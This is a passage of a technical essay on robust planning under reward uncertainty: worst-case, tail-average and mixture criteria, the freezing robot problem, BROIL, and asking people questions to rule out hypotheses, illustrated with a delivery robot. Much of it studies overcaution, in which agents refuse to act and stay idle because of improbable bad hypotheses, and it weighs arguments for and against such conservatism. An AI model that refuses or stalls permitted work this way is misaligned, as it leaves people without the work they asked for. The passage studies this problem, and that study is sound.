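The stricter planner in inverse reward design takes a separate minimum at every time step. Suppose a route crosses nine new surfaces, one cell of each, and their weights are independent with standard deviation σ. With 100 samples, the expected penalties are

- per step: 9 × 2.51σ = 22.6σ
- whole trajectory: √9 × 2.51σ = 7.5σ

The whole-trajectory penalty is smaller because in any single sample some surfaces are better than average and partly offset the others. If σ is 1 and the parcel is worth 10, the whole-trajectory planner delivers it but the per-step planner does not. The difference disappears if all nine cells have the same new surface, since one bad weight then applies to all of them.

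Taking the minimum reward separately at each step in effect adds hypotheses that nobody sampled. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* proves that planning state by state finds the worst case over a larger set, in which the reward at each state varies independently. With 100 samples and nine surfaces, this set contains up to 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, combinations. The paper describes a self-driving car that might never approach its destination under such a rule, whereas a car that ignored reward uncertainty might drive to the wrong place.

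The same paper tested the difference on a small problem by drawing 1,000 reward functions with correlated errors across states and measuring average performance in the worst 5 percent of cases. The planner that treated the reward function as a whole did better on this measure than the one that treated each state separately, and was less sensitive to errors in the assumed amount of uncertainty. The second planner's extra caution therefore lowered performance even in the bad cases it was meant to guard against.

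Computing the whole-trajectory minimum is not especially hard when the hypotheses form a finite list. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes it as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently:

maximise t, subject to t ≤ Σ μ(s,a) rᵢ(s,a) for every hypothesis i

Here μ(s,a) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less, and rᵢ(s,a) is the expected reward for doing so under hypothesis i. Each hypothesis adds one inequality. The best policy may have to randomise and can depend on where the agent starts. A per-step minimum is simpler, because the builder can replace the reward at each cell with its lowest sampled value and run an ordinary planner.

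Recent work on language models also takes separate minimums, one for each response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes an ensemble of models, each of which implies a reward for every response to a prompt. The method scores each response by the lowest of these rewards, so the worst case can come from a different model each time. Before taking the minimum, it subtracts each model's average reward for a reference set, which consists of responses to the same prompt from outside that model's share of the data.

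Despite these drawbacks, the per-step version did better in Lavaland, where switching to it made a bigger difference than any other planning choice that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied. They suspect that its advantage came from their approximate sampling. A per-step planner can use a different sample for each type of terrain, so it needs only one with a bad weight for each, whereas a whole-trajectory planner needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every type at once.

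For example, suppose that each of three terrain types has an independent 10 percent chance of a bad weight in any one sample. In 100 samples, each type will almost certainly have a bad weight at least once. But the chance that at least one sample has bad weights for all three is only 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent.

This explanation is plausible, but Lavaland favours cautious planners, so the comparison cannot show that the per-step version is better overall. The comparison is worth repeating on maps where some of the new terrain is a useful shortcut.

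### How inaction preserves itself

An agent that stays put gathers no evidence against the hypotheses that keep it there. The delivery robot refuses the Familiar route because of H9. One trip could show whether H9 is true, if someone told the robot afterwards what the trip was worth. But the robot never makes the trip, so it has the same posterior and makes the same choice the next morning.

Grand-Clément gives an example of how feedback raises the total reward an agent can guarantee. An agent chooses repeatedly between two actions without knowing which one always gives a reward of 1 and which always gives 0. If it never sees its rewards, its best guarantee comes from choosing at random each time. If it does see them, one random choice reveals which action is better. When each reward counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, seeing the rewards raises the guaranteed total from 5 to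 9.5.

The delivery robot would also benefit if it planned three trips and learned the value of each one afterwards. It can take the Familiar route first. If it loses 1, H9 must be true, and it can take the New route twice for +1 each time, for a total of +1. Otherwise it gains 2 and can repeat the Familiar route twice, for a total of +6. Even the lower total is better than staying at the depot, so a worst-case planner would leave. It would still not try the New route first, because under H10 it would lose 20, which later trips could not recover.

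This solution depends on the list having gaps. If the builder also includes every blend of the ten hypotheses, one of them combines 90 percent of H9 with 10 percent of H10. Both routes have a negative value under that blend, so the robot loses on every trip and feedback cannot help. Grand-Clément proves more generally that seeing the rewards does not improve the worst-case guarantee when the set of rewards includes all such blends and is closed and bounded. The blends make no difference for a robot that receives no feedback, because its worst case is always one of the original hypotheses. A builder who adds the blends to make the list complete may therefore remove the benefit of learning.

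Small samples can end the robot's inaction by accident. If the robot draws a new sample of 10 hypotheses every morning, it almost never stays at the depot for ten days in a row. With 20 hypotheses it does so about 7 percent of the time, and with 50 about 90 percent. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this randomness deliberately, so that the agent explores while it plans cautiously. According to the paper, a larger sample reduces bias but can lead to over-exploitation, meaning that the agent keeps repeating what already looks best. However, sampling noise is an indiscriminate way to explore, since with 10 hypotheses the robot's first trip is more likely to be on the New route than on the familiar one.

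People can get stuck in a related way. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, models "pessimism traps", in which people follow their predecessors into less ambitious goals. The work also designs subsidies, again an outside intervention, that move a community out of these traps.

### The freezing robot problem

Robots navigating crowds showed a similar paralysis years before inverse reward design. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes planners that classify every forward path as unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres, although a usable path typically exists.

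Over-wide predictions seemed to be the cause. A common method predicted each pedestrian's path separately, assuming a constant speed and direction with some random variation. The region where a person might be grows with each future step, and the regions for several people soon cover the whole passage. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes the union of these predictions as blocking all the robot's possible movements. The union works much like a per-step minimum, because it places every pedestrian in the most inconvenient position at once.

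Researchers first tried to narrow the predictions by improving models of how individuals walk or by capping the uncertainty, reasoning that the robot would soon replan with new observations. This worked in sparse crowds, but Trautman and Krause concluded that predictive uncertainty has "little to do with" the problem.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a robot can get stuck in a crowd even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. Each additional person takes up part of a fixed area, so the robot's best path gets worse as the crowd grows, until no acceptable path remains. Uncertainty can only make this worse. People who walk shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, even if they would gladly make one. Excessive evasion is also dangerous, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

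What Trautman and Krause changed was the assumption that people ignore the robot. Their model predicts the robot and the pedestrians together. It starts with separate predictions for each, then multiplies the probability of any combination of paths by a factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α (between 0.9 and 0.99 in the experiments) sets the strength of the effect. Paths that nearly collide become improbable, so the model predicts that people and the robot will make room for one another. Trautman rejected a model in which pedestrians always give way because it would make the robot aggressive. If someone does not move aside, the new observations outweigh the predicted cooperation and the robot goes around.

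Trautman tested the approach in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall. At densities near one person per square metre, a version that also modelled where people were heading performed about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

The parallel with reward uncertainty is only partial, since these robots were unsure about people's movements, not about what their designers wanted. Still, their example suggests that reducing uncertainty may not fully solve the problem. An agent that plans for the worst-case reward may remain stuck even after its builder narrows the hypotheses if its model leaves out the people who could answer its questions or stop it.

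### Narrowing the hypotheses

Bounding the possible rewards is the simplest remedy, but its effect is limited because even a small loss triggers the veto condition. For example, if the builder raised the New route's value under H10 from −20 to −0.5, the robot would still stay at the depot.

A bound on the possible loss helps when a plan combines an uncertain loss with a known gain. Suppose a robot is certain that delivering a parcel is worth 10 and assumes that no new surface has a value below −3 per cell. It will then cross up to three new cells to deliver the parcel. But it will also do this if the new surface is lava, with a true value of −100 per cell. A bound tight enough to permit useful work may therefore exclude the disaster that worst-case planning was meant to prevent.

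An informative prior can reduce the penalty without a hard limit. In the ellipsoid example, a delivery across two cells of a new surface had a lowest value of −2.2 when the standard deviation per cell was 3. If experience with other surfaces justified a standard deviation of 1, the lowest value would be +5.5 and the robot would make the delivery. But that experience may not apply to the new surface. A prior based on resemblance to known terrain would have failed in the reward-hacking condition of Lavaland, where one sensor reported lava as the target.

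No choice of spread helps if the hypotheses cannot express the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its red, green and blue colour values. A weighted sum of these values is unlikely to match what the designer wants from grass, dirt and lava, so the true reward would probably be missing from the posterior, however many samples the planner drew.

The builder can also drop hypotheses that the evidence contradicts, such as any whose probability falls below 1 percent. Suppose a person watches a human driver take the Familiar route and comments on the result. A favourable comment is a quarter as likely under H9 as under the other hypotheses. One favourable comment reduces the probability of H9 from 10 percent to 2.7 percent, and a second reduces it to 0.7 percent. The planner then drops H9, and the robot starts delivering parcels. The probability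 of H10 rises to about 11 percent, so the robot still avoids the New route.

This remedy relies on a correct model of how people produce the evidence. Inverse reward design uses a simple error model, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors by designers as a problem for future work. A designer who forgets the same hazard every time could repeatedly supply evidence against the true hypothesis. A probability cut-off also takes no account of severity. A 1 percent cut-off would discard a hypothesis with a probability of 0.5 percent whether the threatened loss was 20 or 20 million.

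## Limiting how much weight the worst hypotheses get

A builder can also keep every hypothesis and limit how much the worst ones count. Several criteria from finance and operations research lie between the mean and the worst case. Each has a parameter that sets how cautious the agent is, and each tends to fail in its own way.

### Quantiles and tail averages

A planner can sort the reward hypotheses by how well a given plan does under each, from worst to best. In *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, Chen and Bowling describe a family of criteria that differ only in how much weight they give to each position in this order. Equal weights produce the mean, while putting all the weight on the worst position produces the worst-case rule.

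A quantile, which financial analysts call value at risk (VaR), places all the weight on one position further up. Let V(a) be the value of plan a under a hypothesis drawn from the posterior. The quantile at level α is the highest value that the plan reaches or exceeds with probability at least α:

VaR_α(a) = max { x : P(V(a) ≥ x) ≥ α }

At α = 0.9, roughly the worst 10 percent of the posterior has no effect on the score, whether the plan would lose 2 there or 2 million. Finding the best policy for a given quantile is also NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method covers every case. Chen and Bowling mention an efficient method for normally distributed rewards.

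The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the plan's mean value over the worst share q of the posterior. A formula that also works for a short list of hypotheses is

CVaR_q(a) = max over σ of ( σ − (1/q) · E[max(0, σ − V(a))] )

Here σ is a threshold, and the expectation is the plan's average shortfall below it. With q = 20 percent and σ = 1, the New route falls short only under H10, by 21, so the average shortfall is 2.1. Dividing by 0.2 gives 10.5, and the score is 1 − 10.5 = −9.5, which is the average of −20 and +1. No other threshold gives a higher score.

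As Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) note, the tail average is a lower bound on the corresponding quantile and reflects how low the values below that quantile are. It also avoids one of the problems with sampled minimums, because drawing more samples makes the estimate more accurate without making the planner steadily more cautious. For a normal posterior, the tail average equals the ellipsoid formula with κ = 1.75 for the worst 10 percent and κ = 1.40 for the worst 20 percent. The delivery across two cells of a new surface, which scored −2.2 with κ = 2, scores −0.7 with κ = 1.75 and +1.5 with κ = 1.40.

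The weakness of the tail average is its sensitivity to extreme values. If the posterior has Cauchy tails, the average over the worst share of outcomes is minus infinity for every share below 100 percent, while the 10 percent quantile is only 3.1 scale units below the centre.

### Mixtures and k-of-N sampling

A planner can combine the mean with the tail average:

score(a) = λ · mean(a) + (1 − λ) · CVaR_q(a)

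Setting λ = 1 gives the mean, and setting λ = 0 gives the tail average alone. A builder can easily misjudge λ because a value that sounds balanced may be very cautious. With λ = 0.5 and q = 5 percent, the planner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis in the tail by 0.5 + 0.5/0.05 = 10.5 and that of every other hypothesis by 0.5. A hypothesis in the tail therefore counts 21 times as much as an equally likely one outside it.

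Chen and Bowling propose k-of-N sampling, which draws N hypotheses and averages the plan's value over the k worst. The plan's score is the expected value of this average. When k equals N, the score is the mean over all hypotheses, and as N grows with k/N fixed, it approaches the tail average for the worst share k/N. The algorithm draws new hypotheses at every optimisation step, so no single sample determines the plan.

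The planner's caution depends on the values of k and N, not only on their ratio. Chen and Bowling planned insulin doses for three meals a day in a simplified simulation of diabetes, where both the rewards and the patient's response were uncertain. They tested the policies on more than 10,000 sampled models. The 10-of-50 policy did worse than the 1-of-5 policy in the favourable models and slightly better in the worst 20 percent. In the delivery example, the Familiar route scores 0.77 with 1-of-5 and 0.50 with 10-of-50.

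They also prove that a planner can efficiently approximate the best policy whenever the weight changes smoothly enough and never increases from worse positions to better ones. This result covers tail averages and k-of-N sampling. A quantile violates the second condition because it gives its chosen position more weight than any worse position.

### Variance penalties and uncertainty budgets

Investors have long traded the mean against the variance, which suggests the score

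score(a) = mean(a) − c · variance(a)

where c sets the degree of caution. Variance counts unexpectedly good results as risk. With c = 0.05, the delivery robot takes the New route, which scores 1.96 against 1.66 for the Familiar route. If the New route were worth +100 instead of +10 under H1, its mean would rise to 15.1, but its variance would increase so much that its score would fall to −29. The robot would then reject the route because it might be better than expected. The score also depends on the units, since doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Using the standard deviation, as the ellipsoid does, solves the problem of units but still penalises good surprises.

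A budget of uncertainty, which Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced in 2004, limits how many things can go wrong at once. Suppose that feature j has a usual weight μⱼ, and that its weight may differ from this by up to dⱼ. If at most Γ features can be at their worst, a plan with features φ has the lowest value

μ·φ − (the sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼ|φⱼ|)

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel worth 10 by a route that crosses nine new surfaces, one cell of each. Each surface is usually worth 0 but could be worth −3. If all nine can be at their worst together, the lowest total is 10 − 27 = −17, so the robot stays at home. With Γ = 3, at most three can be, so the lowest total is 10 − 9 = 1 and the robot makes the delivery.

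Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, apply the same idea to states. They assume that the rewards or transition probabilities of at most D states differ from their usual values. Setting D = 0 ignores the uncertainty, while setting D to the total number of states brings back the separate worst case for every state. If states deviate independently with probabilities α₁, α₂, …, whose sum is A, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of deviations is no more than

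A + (1/3) ln(1/δ) · (1 + √(1 + 18A / ln(1/δ)))

For 100 states that each have a 1 percent chance of deviating, this gives 4.6 at δ = 0.05. If a planner allows for four deviations, the true model is therefore among those it considers with at least 95 percent probability. The planner can solve this problem efficiently when only the rewards are uncertain and each state's range has a convenient shape. If transition probabilities are also uncertain, the problem becomes NP-hard. The paper also gives an easier version in which the agent notices each deviation after it happens and counts how many remain, as a helicopter pilot might with storms along a route.

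The bound depends on independence, which often fails with novel features. If a surface the designer forgot covers 30 states, all 30 may be bad together. Counting surfaces instead of states would fix this, but then a budget of one would be enough for the worst case to include lava. The budget therefore helps when caution comes from many small doubts, but makes little difference when it comes from a single possible disaster.

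### The delivery example under each criterion

The table shows which of the three plans each criterion selects. The mixture uses the tail average over the worst 10 percent.

| Criterion | Stay | Familiar route | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile at level α | α above 0.9 | α above 0.8, up to 0.9 | α up to 0.8 |
| Tail average over share q | q below 15% | q from 15% to 45% | q above 45% |
| Mixture with weight λ on the mean | λ below 0.37 | λ from 0.37 to 0.81 | λ above 0.81 |
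| Mean minus c times variance | c above 2.10 | c from 0.054 to 2.10 | c below 0.054 |
| 1-of-N sampling | N of 11 or more | N from 3 to 10 | N of 1 or 2 |

For example, the worst 10 percent for each plan is a single hypothesis, so the tail average is 0 for Stay, −1 for the Familiar route and −20 for the New route, and the robot stays. At 20 percent, the Familiar route scores (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 and the New route −9.5, so the robot takes the Familiar route. At 50 percent, the New route scores (−20 + 1 + 30)/5 = 2.2 and the Familiar route 1.4, so the robot takes the New route.

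Now suppose the New route is worth −1,000 under H10 instead of −20. Its mean falls to −91.9, so a planner that maximises the mean takes the Familiar route. So does a planner that uses a tail average at any share, or the mixture, the variance penalty or 1-of-N sampling at any setting. The quantile row does not change, so at α = 0.8 the robot still takes the New route, with a one in ten chance of losing 1,000.

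Neither response is always right. If H10 describes a real danger, the quantile planner is reckless. But the −1,000 might come from a wide prior over a surface that nobody has studied. A planner that uses the mean would then be relying on a number that the builder more or less made up, since it chooses the New route only if the loss under H10 is below 64. A builder who replaces the worst case with an average still has to decide how bad the worst hypotheses can be.

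### Balancing the mean and the tail in imitation learning

Brown and colleagues use the mixture in a method called BROIL, short for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning. It plans for a set of reward functions sampled from a posterior, which may come from demonstrations, a prior or a written reward. The planner finds the best policy with a linear program like the one for the whole-trajectory minimum. The program chooses the visit frequencies μ(s,a), the threshold σ and a shortfall zᵢ for each hypothesis i:

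maximise λ Σ pᵢVᵢ + (1 − λ)(σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢzᵢ)

subject to

- Vᵢ = Σ μ(s,a) rᵢ(s,a), the policy's value under hypothesis i
- zᵢ ≥ σ − Vᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every hypothesis i
- Σₐ μ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) μ(s′,a′) for every state s
- μ(s,a) ≥ 0

The third condition requires visits to a state to equal the probability p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states, with discount factor γ. Dividing μ(s,a) by the total for state s gives the probability of choosing action a there. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

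The linear program can also randomise, which changes the choices in the delivery example. For λ between 0.25 and 0.83, the best policy takes the New route one time in eight and the Familiar route otherwise. This policy loses 0.75 on average under both H9 and H10, while always taking the Familiar route loses 1 in the worst case. However, if H10 is true, the robot still loses 20 whenever it takes the New route. The criterion guards against uncertainty about the reward function, but not against bad outcomes from the policy's own randomness. A builder who cares about the result of each trip should restrict the planner to deterministic policies.

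In Brown and colleagues' first experiment, doing nothing is the risky choice. A factory's machines age through four stages, and at each stage the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Replacing parts has a normally distributed cost. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but with a long tail that grows as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and used the worst 1 percent as the tail. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Intermediate settings slightly reduced expected reward and greatly improved results in the tail. As in the earlier example of the urgent medicine, a cautious planner acts when its model includes the cost of waiting.

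The second experiment was a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. A single demonstration led to the exit over white cells, which suggested that red was worse but not how much worse. It also gave no guidance for the top right of the grid, where a shortcut to the exit crossed red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior, took the worst 5 percent as the tail and compared two versions of the objective:

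- Robust: the planner scores a policy by its own reward, Vᵢ(π).
- Baseline regret: the planner scores it by its advantage over the demonstrator, Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(demonstrator).

At λ = 0, the robust version took a shortcut through one red cell because white cells were probably costly too, which made a long detour over them risky. The baseline-regret version avoided red because the demonstrator had visited only white cells, so a shortcut looked bad by comparison under any hypothesis in which red was terrible. As λ rose, this version took the shortcut more readily.

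The reference point matters here too. In the delivery example, if the demonstrator took the Familiar route, the baseline-regret version would take the Familiar route for tail shares up to 45 percent and the New route above that, so it would never choose Stay. Baseline regret therefore suits an agent whose demonstrator is competent and safe.

A purely worst-case method, LPAL, also avoided red, but it tried to match the demonstrator's feature counts so closely that it behaved erratically and did not always reach the exit quickly. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores risk, sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL had better mean and tail performance than both. But the comparison used the same posterior that BROIL had optimised for, so it shows that the optimisation worked without testing whether the posterior was right.

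### Extending the method to continuous control

The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known model of how actions change them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) removed both requirements in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every reward hypothesis, and finds which hypotheses make up the tail. It then adjusts the policy in small steps, giving extra weight to improvements under those hypotheses. This takes more computation than ordinary policy-gradient training but no extra experience in the environment.

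In one task, a simulated robot could reach its goal directly across grey ground or go around it. Crossing had a 70 percent chance of earning a bonus of 40 or 50, a 20 percent chance of making no difference, a 5 percent chance of a penalty of 40, and a 5 percent chance of a penalty of 500. The mean was +5. With a high λ, the robot drove straight across. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the grey ground, and at low settings it took a long way around. But λ = 0, the most cautious setting, produced a policy that did worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both the mean and the tail. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, because the method updates on only a few extreme hypotheses.

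The other experiments inferred rewards from human preferences between demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot had to collect trash in a white area and stay out of the grey border. It was given three pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair marked. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 3.4 for the best of five other methods. It spent 0.1 steps in the border, while the others averaged at least 1.2.

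Caution made this robot more active. Being in the white area correlated with good demonstrations, so the average reward function gave it about as much reward as collecting trash, and a robot that planned for the average had little reason to collect any. But many individual hypotheses gave the white area negative reward, so a robot that just stayed there would do badly under them, and the cautious planner collected trash instead. As with the machines, this depended on the evidence giving some reason to doubt that idleness was good.

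In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The demonstrations never entered an uncertain region that sometimes blocked the way in the tests. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps in that region and 102.0 at the target, while an agent that planned for the mean reward spent 13.5 steps in the region and 94.5 at the target. The difference at the target is small compared with the spread between runs. In the Atari game *Boxing*, where the score is hits landed minus hits received, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and the best alternative scored 1.7.

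These experiments used λ = 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for the arm and 0.3 for *Boxing*. The values reported for TrashBot and *Boxing* were the best of those tried. A builder who does not know the true reward cannot choose λ this way, and the wide range suggests that no default would have suited all three.

### Learning to be cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent could discover a cautious action without being told which action was cautious. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards, each from a different random starting point. The networks' predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in new ones, so the networks act as samples from a posterior. The planner combines k-of-N sampling with counterfactual regret minimisation, a game-playing algorithm that shifts the policy towards actions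 that would have done better. They proved that this combination also works for tasks without a fixed end, provided that only the rewards are uncertain.

In the first task, the agent saw handwritten digits and earned +1 for naming one correctly. An eleventh action, which the authors interpret as asking for help, always earned +0.25. They then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters. A planner without caution asked for help less than 2 percent of the time on clothing, because one of the ten digits usually looked promising. The results for the most cautious setting, 1-of-20, depended on how the authors posed the problem:

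| Images | Help when planning for all images together | Help when planning for each image alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 6% | 68% |

The worst reward functions are those that are worst on average over the whole set when the agent plans for all images together, and those that are worst for a single image when it plans for that image alone. This is the difference between taking a minimum per trajectory and per step, and it matters as much here as the choice of k and N. Even the most cautious agents asked for help on fewer than 2 percent of familiar digits, and accuracy stayed between 96.9 and 99.4 percent across all settings. When the 1-of-20 agent did not ask for help with a letter, the letter usually resembled a digit, as *o* and *s* do.

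The next task had no help action. Naming digit a gave a reward of a + 1 if correct and −(a + 2)/9 if wrong. A random guess had the same average reward whichever digit the agent named, but higher digits were riskier. The cautious planners chose lower digits for unfamiliar images. In a third task, asking for help gave a reward of +1/20 when a signal showed that help was available and −11/9 otherwise. The cautious agents asked for help when it was available and chose low digits when it was not.

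A robust planner can fall back on a safe action only if that action is safe across its hypotheses, so the agents needed enough evidence to recognise a safe option. When the rewards were noisy and the networks were trained on only 1 percent of the digits, lowering k/N did not make the agents ask for help more often, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help always gave about the same reward. With 10 percent of the digits, the link between k/N and asking for help was stronger than with the full set.

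Finally, the agent drove a car on a grid. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and the penalty for hitting one was twice the car's speed. In the test, they also appeared on the road. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and had fewer, slower collisions, while the others almost always drove at full speed. Some networks had generalised the penalty to obstacles on the road, and the cautious planner acted on those networks' predictions.

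The new situations had no true reward, so the paper judged the behaviour by whether it looked cautious. Slower driving may be sensible here, but the experiment cannot show whether the most cautious car was too slow. The paper also leaves the choice of k and N to the practitioner.

### The dispute over how far to relax

Researchers disagree about how far a builder should move away from the worst-case rule. The argument for keeping it is that if the intended reward is among the hypotheses, a plan's true value is guaranteed to be at least as high as its worst-case score, so an agent that uses Stay as its reference never does worse than staying. A tail average over the worst 20 percent lacks this guarantee. It gives the Familiar route a score of +0.5, but that route loses 1 if H9 is true. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, a post about artificial general intelligence, appeals to a similar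 intuition with the example of a human assistant named Ahmed. When Ahmed feels torn, his employer wants him to do only what he considers clearly good in all respects or, better still, to stop and ask. This is persuasive where asking is quick and someone is there to answer.

The opposing argument is that a guarantee has little value if it makes the agent useless. The owner of a robot that never leaves the depot will probably replace it with one that plans for the mean reward, which has no protection. The relaxed rule also keeps a weaker guarantee, that the plan's true value is at least its score with probability 1 − q or more, because the tail average never exceeds the corresponding quantile. However, this probability comes from the posterior, which for a novel feature is only the prior, so the weaker guarantee is least reliable for the unforeseen harms that motivated the caution. The strict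 guarantee also fails if the builder left the true reward off the list.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* that there is no principled way to choose an intermediate setting for agents that hold back from fully optimising an imperfect goal. These include quantilizers, which choose at random among the best fraction of actions, and agents with a pessimism parameter β. Their behaviour is predictable at the extremes, but in the middle, a setting that works well in one plausible world may be disastrous in another, and the builder does not know which world is real. In Armstrong's example, a conservative agent finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons, and what it should do depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

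A commenter on the post suggested that a critical setting should produce a large gap between the scores of neighbouring policies. But the scores come from the agent's own hypotheses, so the gap would appear only if those hypotheses already reflected the danger. The same commenter called ranking policies a hard, unsolved problem.

Armstrong's later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, argues against maximising the minimum at all. A builder with a good reason to think that the minimum would avoid some problem can use that reason to improve the utility functions, then maximise their average. For example, a utility function can include a penalty that grows exponentially as suffering increases. An agent maximising the average is then cautious about suffering but can still weigh it against other things. By contrast, Armstrong shows that if some essential quantity is already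 below its acceptable level, an agent maximising the minimum would give up nearly everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it.

Armstrong grants that taking the minimum might limit losses in situations nobody has thought of, but replies that a theorem proving this would itself help to design a better average. This reply is convincing when the builder can say how bad each outcome would be, but weaker when the builder badly misjudges the size of a loss. If the builder enters −20 for a loss that is really −1,000, a planner that maximises the mean takes the New route. The worst-case rule rejects it either way, because the veto condition depends only on the sign of the loss. This makes the rule too cautious about small losses, but it also protects against underestimating large ones.

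### Choosing the parameter

A builder can set the tail share by working out which gambles it permits. Suppose a plan gains g with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. For any share q of at least p, its tail average is above zero when

L < g(q/p − 1)

When a gamble has a 10 percent chance of loss, a planner with q = 20 percent accepts it if the loss is no larger than the gain. With q = 50 percent, the planner accepts a loss of up to four times the gain, and a planner that uses the mean accepts up to nine times. The builder can ask the people affected which of these gambles they would take and set q to match.

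The choice of the tail share q matters less when the possible loss is catastrophic. If the loss is a million times the gain, even an agent that maximizes mean reward rejects the plan unless the chance of loss is below about one in a million. A builder worried about catastrophes should spend more effort on realistic estimates of the loss and its probability than on the exact value of q.

A separate limit can handle losses that nobody would accept. The planner first rejects any plan whose value falls below the limit under at least one hypothesis, then chooses the remaining plan with the highest mean or tail average. With a limit of −5, the delivery robot rejects the New route and takes the Familiar route, which has the higher mean of the two remaining plans. With a limit of −25, it takes the New route. In an emergency, every plan may fall below the limit, so the planner still needs an acceptable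 fallback.

Repeating a task does not average out uncertainty about the reward. If H10 is true, the New route loses 20 on every trip, so a robot that took it 100 times without feedback would lose 2,000. The builder should therefore compare the limit with the total loss that could build up before someone notices, not the loss from one trip.

If the robot learns the value of each trip afterwards and can recover from a loss, the worst-case rule favours more exploration. For T trips, starting with the New route guarantees the smaller of T (under H9) and 2T − 22 (under H10, where the robot loses 20 once and then switches to the Familiar route). Starting with the Familiar route guarantees only T − 2, because under H9 the robot loses 1 before it switches. With 21 or more trips, the worst-case planner therefore takes the New route first. As in the earlier example with three trips, this works only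 if the list of hypotheses has gaps. The robot must also be able to make up the loss later. If losing 20 means ending up in a river, there are no later trips, and the planner avoids the New route at the start however many trips are scheduled.

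## Asking questions that rule out hypotheses

The criteria between the mean and the worst case change how an agent responds to its uncertainty but don't reduce it. An agent can reduce its uncertainty with a query, which is a question to a person. The answer updates the agent's posterior and can rule out the hypothesis that blocks a plan. A robot that never leaves the depot never learns from experience whether leaving is safe, but it can ask about a surface without crossing it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) built a method in which the user judges hypothetical behaviour, so the agent can learn which states are unsafe without visiting them.

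### From a blocking hypothesis to a question

An agent that plans for the worst case can repeat four steps until it has an acceptable plan or runs out of useful questions.

1. Find the blocking hypotheses. For each plan with a good mean value, the agent lists the hypotheses under which the plan is no better than the null action. In the delivery example, H9 blocks the Familiar route and H10 blocks the New route.
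2. Phrase a question about behaviour. H10 is a setting of numerical weights, and few people could say whether it is correct. But a person can say whether they would rather have the robot cross the new surface with the parcel or leave the parcel at the depot. Crossing is the worse choice only under H10, so the answer shows whether H10 is true.
3. Update the posterior. If answers are always truthful, the agent deletes the hypotheses that contradict the answer and rescales the remaining probabilities. Otherwise it applies Bayes' rule with a model of how people answer.
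4. Plan again with the same rule.

Comparing a plan with the null action is efficient because it tests the veto condition directly. If ten out of a hundred hypotheses blocked the New route, ruling out nine of them one at a time would still leave the robot at the depot. A single truthful answer to the comparison would either rule out all ten or show that one of them is true.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a common model of how people compare two plans A and B:

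P(A preferred to B) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)))

Here r is the total reward of a plan, and β measures how reliably the person answers. Alice's written reward gave no information about lava because her training map had no lava. But a comparison gives information about lava if only one of the two plans crosses it, since the answer then depends on lava's weight.

With β = 1, a person would prefer the New route to Stay under H10 about twice in a billion answers, so one favourable answer practically eliminates H10. Under H9, the person would prefer the Familiar route to Stay 27 percent of the time, so one favourable answer lowers the probability of H9 only from 10 to 3.3 percent. The model therefore treats answers about disasters as almost infallible, which is reasonable if the person knows what the new surface is like but dangerous if they are guessing.

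### Two questions for the delivery robot

Suppose that answers are truthful and that the robot can ask one question before it applies the worst-case rule.

| Question | Choice after "yes" (10%) | Choice after "no" (90%) | Guaranteed value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stay | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Is H10 true? | Familiar route | New route | 1 | 8.3 |
| Is H9 true? | New route | Familiar route | 1 | 1.9 |

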